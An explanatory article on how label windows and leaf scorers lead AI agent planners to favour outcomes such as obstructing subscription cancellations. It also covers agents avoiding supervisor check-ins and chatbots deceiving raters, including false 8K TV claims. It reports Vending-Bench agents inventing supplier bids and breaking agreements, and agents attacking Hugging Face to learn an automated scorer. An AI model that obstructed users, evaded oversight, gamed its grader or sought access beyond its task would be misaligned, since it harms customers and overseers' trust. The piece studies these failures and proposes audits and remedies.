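Changing the label makes the planner choose the obstruction instead of the refund, even with the same search depth, language model and three candidates. Nobody designed the scorer to favor obstruction, but customers who can't find a way to cancel are still subscribed on day 90, so they are labeled successes.

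A developer could count both results, with weight $w$ on the 90-day label and $1-w$ on the ticket. The refund then scores $0.9-0.35w$ and the obstruction $0.7+0.05w$. These scores are equal at $w=0.5$, so the planner obstructs whenever the 90-day label has more than half the weight.

A discount factor may not help. Developers usually apply it per agent step, and the agent takes no steps between the end of the conversation and day 90. Discounting per day would shrink all three 90-day scores by the same factor and leave their order unchanged. Daily discounting would favor the refund only if the label also included an early reward, such as one for closing the ticket.

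Longer labels are not always worse. Suppose many obstructed customers eventually leave in anger, so 30% still subscribe after two years, compared with 40% of those given a refund and 45% of those given the partial fix. A two-year label would then select the partial fix.

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a deployed system that worked much like this planner. It ran on Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The language model drafted several replies, a second model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. In one version of the training labels, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least $K$ more messages after it. With $K=1$, any answer from the user was enough. The system searched only one reply ahead, but the label depended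 on the next $K$ user messages.

### Effects inside and beyond the label's window

The Chai system also had effects that these labels did not measure. In live tests, scoring the replies lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised user retention by more than 30%. Irvine and colleagues tracked retention over thirty days, far longer than the next few messages. A label's window limits what the planner selects for, but the planner's choices can still have effects long after that window ends.

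The distinction matters when two replies differ only in their late effects. If both lead to the same number of further messages, training on message counts does not teach a scorer to prefer the one that brings the user back next month. Similarly, an obstructed customer's complaint to a regulator on day 120 cannot lower the score of a step whose label was fixed on day 90.

Vending-Bench, an Andon Labs simulation in which an AI agent runs a vending machine business for a year, has a similar cutoff. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to maximize its bank balance at the end of the year. Claude Opus 5 later set a record average of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints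 that should have led to refunds. A refund reduces the final balance, while lost goodwill reduces it only if sales fall before the year ends. The parallel with the support agent is limited because the goal here came from an instruction rather than a leaf scorer.

Developers who cannot wait for a late result often train on an early signal that correlates with it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how developers chose such a signal for Meta's AI assistant. They measured how several kinds of user reaction correlated with whether people were still active 8 to 14 days after first using the assistant, controlling for factors such as the number of prompts on the first day. They chose "Love" reactions partly because these had the strongest positive correlation. A scorer trained on these reactions predicts whether a reply will get one. Its predictions indicate second-week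 activity only as far as the correlation holds, and selecting replies for the reaction could weaken that correlation.

In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for behavior that predicts when occasional users of Pinterest, an app for finding and saving images, will become regular ones. The correlations depended heavily on how the researchers measured them. Clicks on images seemed to be a good sign when compared with each user's own history, but became a bad sign after the researchers adjusted for how many images people had been shown. Saving images remained a good sign after this adjustment. A planner trained to maximize clicks could therefore have worked against the result its developers wanted.

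A label can also be a forecast of the late result. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) studies recommendations at Spotify, where the full reward might take several weeks to arrive. Its model combines early and complete observations to predict the eventual reward, and updates the prediction as evidence comes in. This approach outperformed both optimizing for short-term signals and waiting for the final result. If a support agent's developers did the same, a label calculated on day 7 could predict the day-90 result, because the forecast would draw on past customers' 90-day results.

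### Why scores favor access and avoiding interruption

A score for eventual success gives a step credit for anything that makes success more likely, including things that are useful only as means. The login page in *AgentPRM* was a simple case. Access to accounts, a larger budget and freedom from interruption help with so many tasks that scorers trained on very different outcomes may all favor steps that secure them. For some means $m$, the extra value is

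$$P(\text{success}\mid m)-P(\text{success}\mid \text{no } m),$$

where both probabilities assume the same policy afterwards and the same situation apart from $m$.

Suppose the support agent's chance of success would rise from 0.60 to 0.80 if it used permission to edit customer accounts. Having that permission is worth 0.10 if the agent's policy uses it half the time, and nothing if the policy never uses it, even if a better agent would benefit from it. Obtaining the permission may also take time or annoy the customer, which lowers the score of the step that requests it.

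If all the agents in the scorer's training data had the same permissions, the labels contain no evidence about the value of having more. The scorer may still generalize from similar attempts, or from pretraining text in which administrators can do things that ordinary users cannot.

The way developers label interrupted attempts can determine whether a planner avoids oversight. In 100 conversations where an agent asks a supervisor to check its plan, the supervisor might take over 20, and the agent might succeed in 48 of the other 80. In another 100 similar conversations, the agent might carry on without asking and succeed in 57. If developers count takeovers as failures, asking scores 0.48 and carrying on scores 0.57, so the planner avoids the supervisor.

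Developers could drop the interrupted attempts, which would raise the score for asking to $48/80=0.60$. This removes the penalty for being interrupted, but it can make reckless steps look good if supervisors intervene mainly when something has gone wrong. A third option is to label every ticket by how it ended, whoever resolved it. If the supervisor resolves 15 of the 20, asking scores 0.63. The agent then has no reason to avoid a supervisor who resolves tickets at least as well as it does.

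An agent can also succeed by influencing the grader. It could change a record, such as marking its own ticket as closed, or mislead the person who gives the rating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied the second case with chatbots that advise shoppers. The shoppers, played by a language model, could not see most of the products' features and had to rely on the chatbot. A purchase that lacked the required feature had a utility of $-1$, buying nothing had a utility of 0, and a suitable purchase scored higher the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

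When the chatbot was trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, its ratings rose steadily while the shoppers' actual utility fell below zero. In one example, it said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Liang and colleagues then simulated the outcome of each purchase and showed it to the rater before asking for a rating. With this change, ratings and utility rose together. A study with human participants also found that this method gave better results.

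Rating these chatbots later was safer, because an early rating depends on what the rater expects to happen, and the chatbot can manipulate that expectation. The support agent's same-day label has the same weakness, since a customer may close the ticket after being promised a refund that never arrives. A 90-day label would reward the false promise less but the obstruction more.

According to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. This finding is not evidence about leaf-scored search.

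### Why long-range scorers are hard to train

Obstructing cancellation ranks first in the table because the scorer uses the exact 90-day probabilities, which a real developer would struggle to estimate. Oh and colleagues consider rollout labels impractical for agents, partly because an agent can't try another continuation after an action that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file. A support agent, for example, can't send a refund, wait 90 days, and then return the customer to the moment before the refund.

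A conversation with ten steps, three candidates per step and eight rollouts per candidate would need 240 rollouts. Each rollout would require a customer in the same situation and a three-month wait. Simulated customers are faster, but the scorer then learns the simulation's predictions about day 90.

Without rollouts, the developer has to compare many different customers, each with one label. They need about 76 customers per step to detect the gap between 0.75 for obstruction and 0.60 for the partial fix at two standard errors. They need about 780 per step to detect the smaller gap between the partial fix and the refund, and the product or its price may have changed by the time the results arrive. Wang and colleagues at Pinterest likewise warn that fixed substitute goals can become outdated as users' interests change.

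Early signals avoid much of the difficulty and expense of measuring long-term outcomes. Irvine and colleagues could use 50 million partial conversations, with a record of how many messages followed each one. To measure thirty-day retention, they had to keep the same users on the same chatbot for the whole period, which they describe as difficult and expensive.

Success can also be too rare to teach a scorer much. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRCA*, sampled a small language model's attempts at several long tasks, as would happen early in training. The model failed in 96.5% of the attempts, and 85.6% of the groups of attempts at the same task contained no successes. A scorer trained on the final results of a group with no successes would learn to score every step near zero, leaving a planner little basis for choosing. Yet 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts contained something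 useful, such as a valid operation or measurable progress.

Their method rewards this progress directly. Before training begins, a language model writes a checklist for each type of task. A step gets credit for finding relevant information or completing a required operation, and loses credit for an invalid action. It gets extra credit if it is the first to satisfy an item on the checklist. The method adds these rewards to the final result. In WebShop, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score by 6.0% to 12.6% over competing methods. Zhang and colleagues used the combined rewards to train a policy. A leaf evaluator trained on the same rewards would predict a mixture of checklist progress and final success, so a developer who knew only that the final result was included could overestimate how much distant consequences affect the evaluator's scores.

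Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, keep the final result as the only source of reward and change how much each step learns from it. The agent periodically summarizes its work and cites the earlier steps that provided important evidence. The method then checks whether similar steps were cited in successful or failed attempts at the same question, and gives step $t$ a weight $w_t$. Training uses

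$$\hat A_t=w_t\hat A,$$

where $\hat A$ measures how the whole attempt's result compared with the others. The weights affect how strongly training reinforces a step, but the reward still comes from the end of the attempt, so it reaches as far as before.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, the method beat the strongest comparison by 8.5 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter model. The test set had only 83 questions, so the difference is about seven. Yin and colleagues recognized that an agent could abuse its role in assigning credit, for example by citing every step. The comparison with other attempts is meant to prevent this.

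Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of methods for dividing credit among an agent's steps, proves that text records of past conversations, however many there are, may not show which of two steps works better. Suppose human staff can see a customer's account type, but the saved transcript leaves it out. They give refunds to type A customers and the partial fix to type B customers, and everyone stays. The records are consistent with a world in which a refund would also have kept every type B customer but the fix would have lost every type A customer. They are equally consistent with a world in which the fix would also have kept every type A customer but a refund would have lost every type B customer. If the two types are equally common, giving everyone a refund keeps 50 percentage points more customers than giving everyone the fix in the first world, and 50 points fewer in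 the second.

This problem disappears if a language model sampled the choices using only the transcript that the scorer receives, because the hidden account type could not then influence the choice except through that transcript. Scorers trained on the model's own attempts are therefore less prone to this problem than scorers trained on records of human staff.

A developer can also restore the exact situation, try both steps, and continue in the same way after each. Zhang proves that this gives an unbiased estimate of the difference between the steps for that particular setup. Loading an old transcript back into the model is not enough, because the transcript omits the customer's account and intentions. With real customers, a developer can instead assign acceptable replies at random, though randomly obstructing customers would be hard to justify.

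Even a well-trained scorer may judge poorly outside the setting it was trained for. Oh and colleagues report that scorers built for one kind of agent task often do poorly on others. A support scorer trained on individual subscribers might misjudge business customers, who may be unable to cancel before their contract ends, whatever the agent does. Obstructing them would gain nothing by day 90 and might lose the renewal.

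### Auditing the support agent

Five questions help a developer find out what a planner like this is selecting for.

The first thing to check is what the label records. The support agent's label is "still subscribed after 90 days", which includes customers who are satisfied, customers who forgot to cancel, and customers who tried to cancel and gave up. Reading a few dozen positive examples would probably reveal this problem faster than studying the search procedure.

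The date of the label also matters. Here it is measured on day 90, so a return visit on day 30 can affect the score but a complaint on day 120 cannot. If the developers used an early signal or a forecast as the label, they should also identify which later results they used to select or train it. Otherwise, a label dated day 7 could seem short-term even though later results shaped it.

The score of 0.75 for obstruction also depends on what the customer encounters later. If the training records come from a time when customers had to phone to cancel, and the company has since added a cancel button, the score is too high. Zhang proposes that researchers who claim to measure a step's contribution should state what they compared it with, what happened afterwards, how far ahead they looked and how they checked success. In the support example, obstruction is worse than a refund by 0.20 under the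 same-day label and better by 0.20 under the 90-day label, so a claim about its contribution means little without these details.

A fourth question is how the agent can influence the label. It needs some influence, because a label it could not affect would be useless for choosing steps. Helping customers is an acceptable way to keep them subscribed, but preventing cancellation or editing the subscription record is not. The developer can write candidate replies that use each unacceptable method and check how the scorer rates them, without sending any to customers. If a reply that disables the cancel link gets the highest score, the planner will choose it as soon as the language model proposes it.

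Finally, the developer should ask whether the planner's choices affect later training data. Irvine and colleagues planned such a loop for Chai, in which they would use new conversations to retrain the language model and the scorer in turn. For the support agent, obstructive conversations would enter the data with mostly positive labels. A language model trained on the successful ones would propose obstruction more often, and the data would contain fewer refunds to compare it with. New results would help correct the scores of steps that the scorer had overrated, but more accurate scores would not remove obstruction, because it really does keep customers subscribed for 90 days.

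### Changing what the planner selects for

The simplest remedy is a shorter label window. With the same-day label, the support agent chooses the refund because obstruction has not had time to improve the measured result. The agent could still get credit for a false promise, so the developers could wait a few days and count a refund as successful only once the money has arrived. The window should be long enough to expose a false promise and short enough that trapping the customer does little to improve the result. Some tasks may have no such window, and a short one will also miss real long-term benefits, such as a repair that prevents problems for years.

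Developers can also keep the 90-day window but narrow what counts as success. They might require that the customer still subscribes and was offered a working one-click cancellation link. Suppose this lowers the score for obstruction to 0.40, because most obstructed customers would leave if they could, while the refund stays at 0.55 and the partial fix drops slightly to 0.58. The planner then sends the partial fix. This remedy covers only the tactics the developers have thought of, and the agent might comply by putting the link at the end of a very long message.

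A third remedy is to have an overseer approve or reject each step at the leaf. The overseer can see that the forms serve only to delay the customer, without knowing how many customers they would retain. Adding a penalty to the 90-day score might not be enough, because obstruction leads the partial fix by 0.15 and still scores higher under any smaller penalty. Replacing the outcome score with approval, or removing rejected steps before scoring, avoids having to set a large enough penalty. The overseer should check claims against account records, since an agent that can mislead shoppers about a television can probably mislead a reviewer about a refund.

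Whichever remedy they choose, developers need a measure of success that the scorer was not trained on. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks, warns that the training and evaluation signals for such agents may share the same assumptions about progress. If the company uses 90-day subscriptions for both training and evaluation, obstructing cancellations will look like an improvement in both. The company would learn more by calling a random sample of customers and asking whether they had wanted to cancel.
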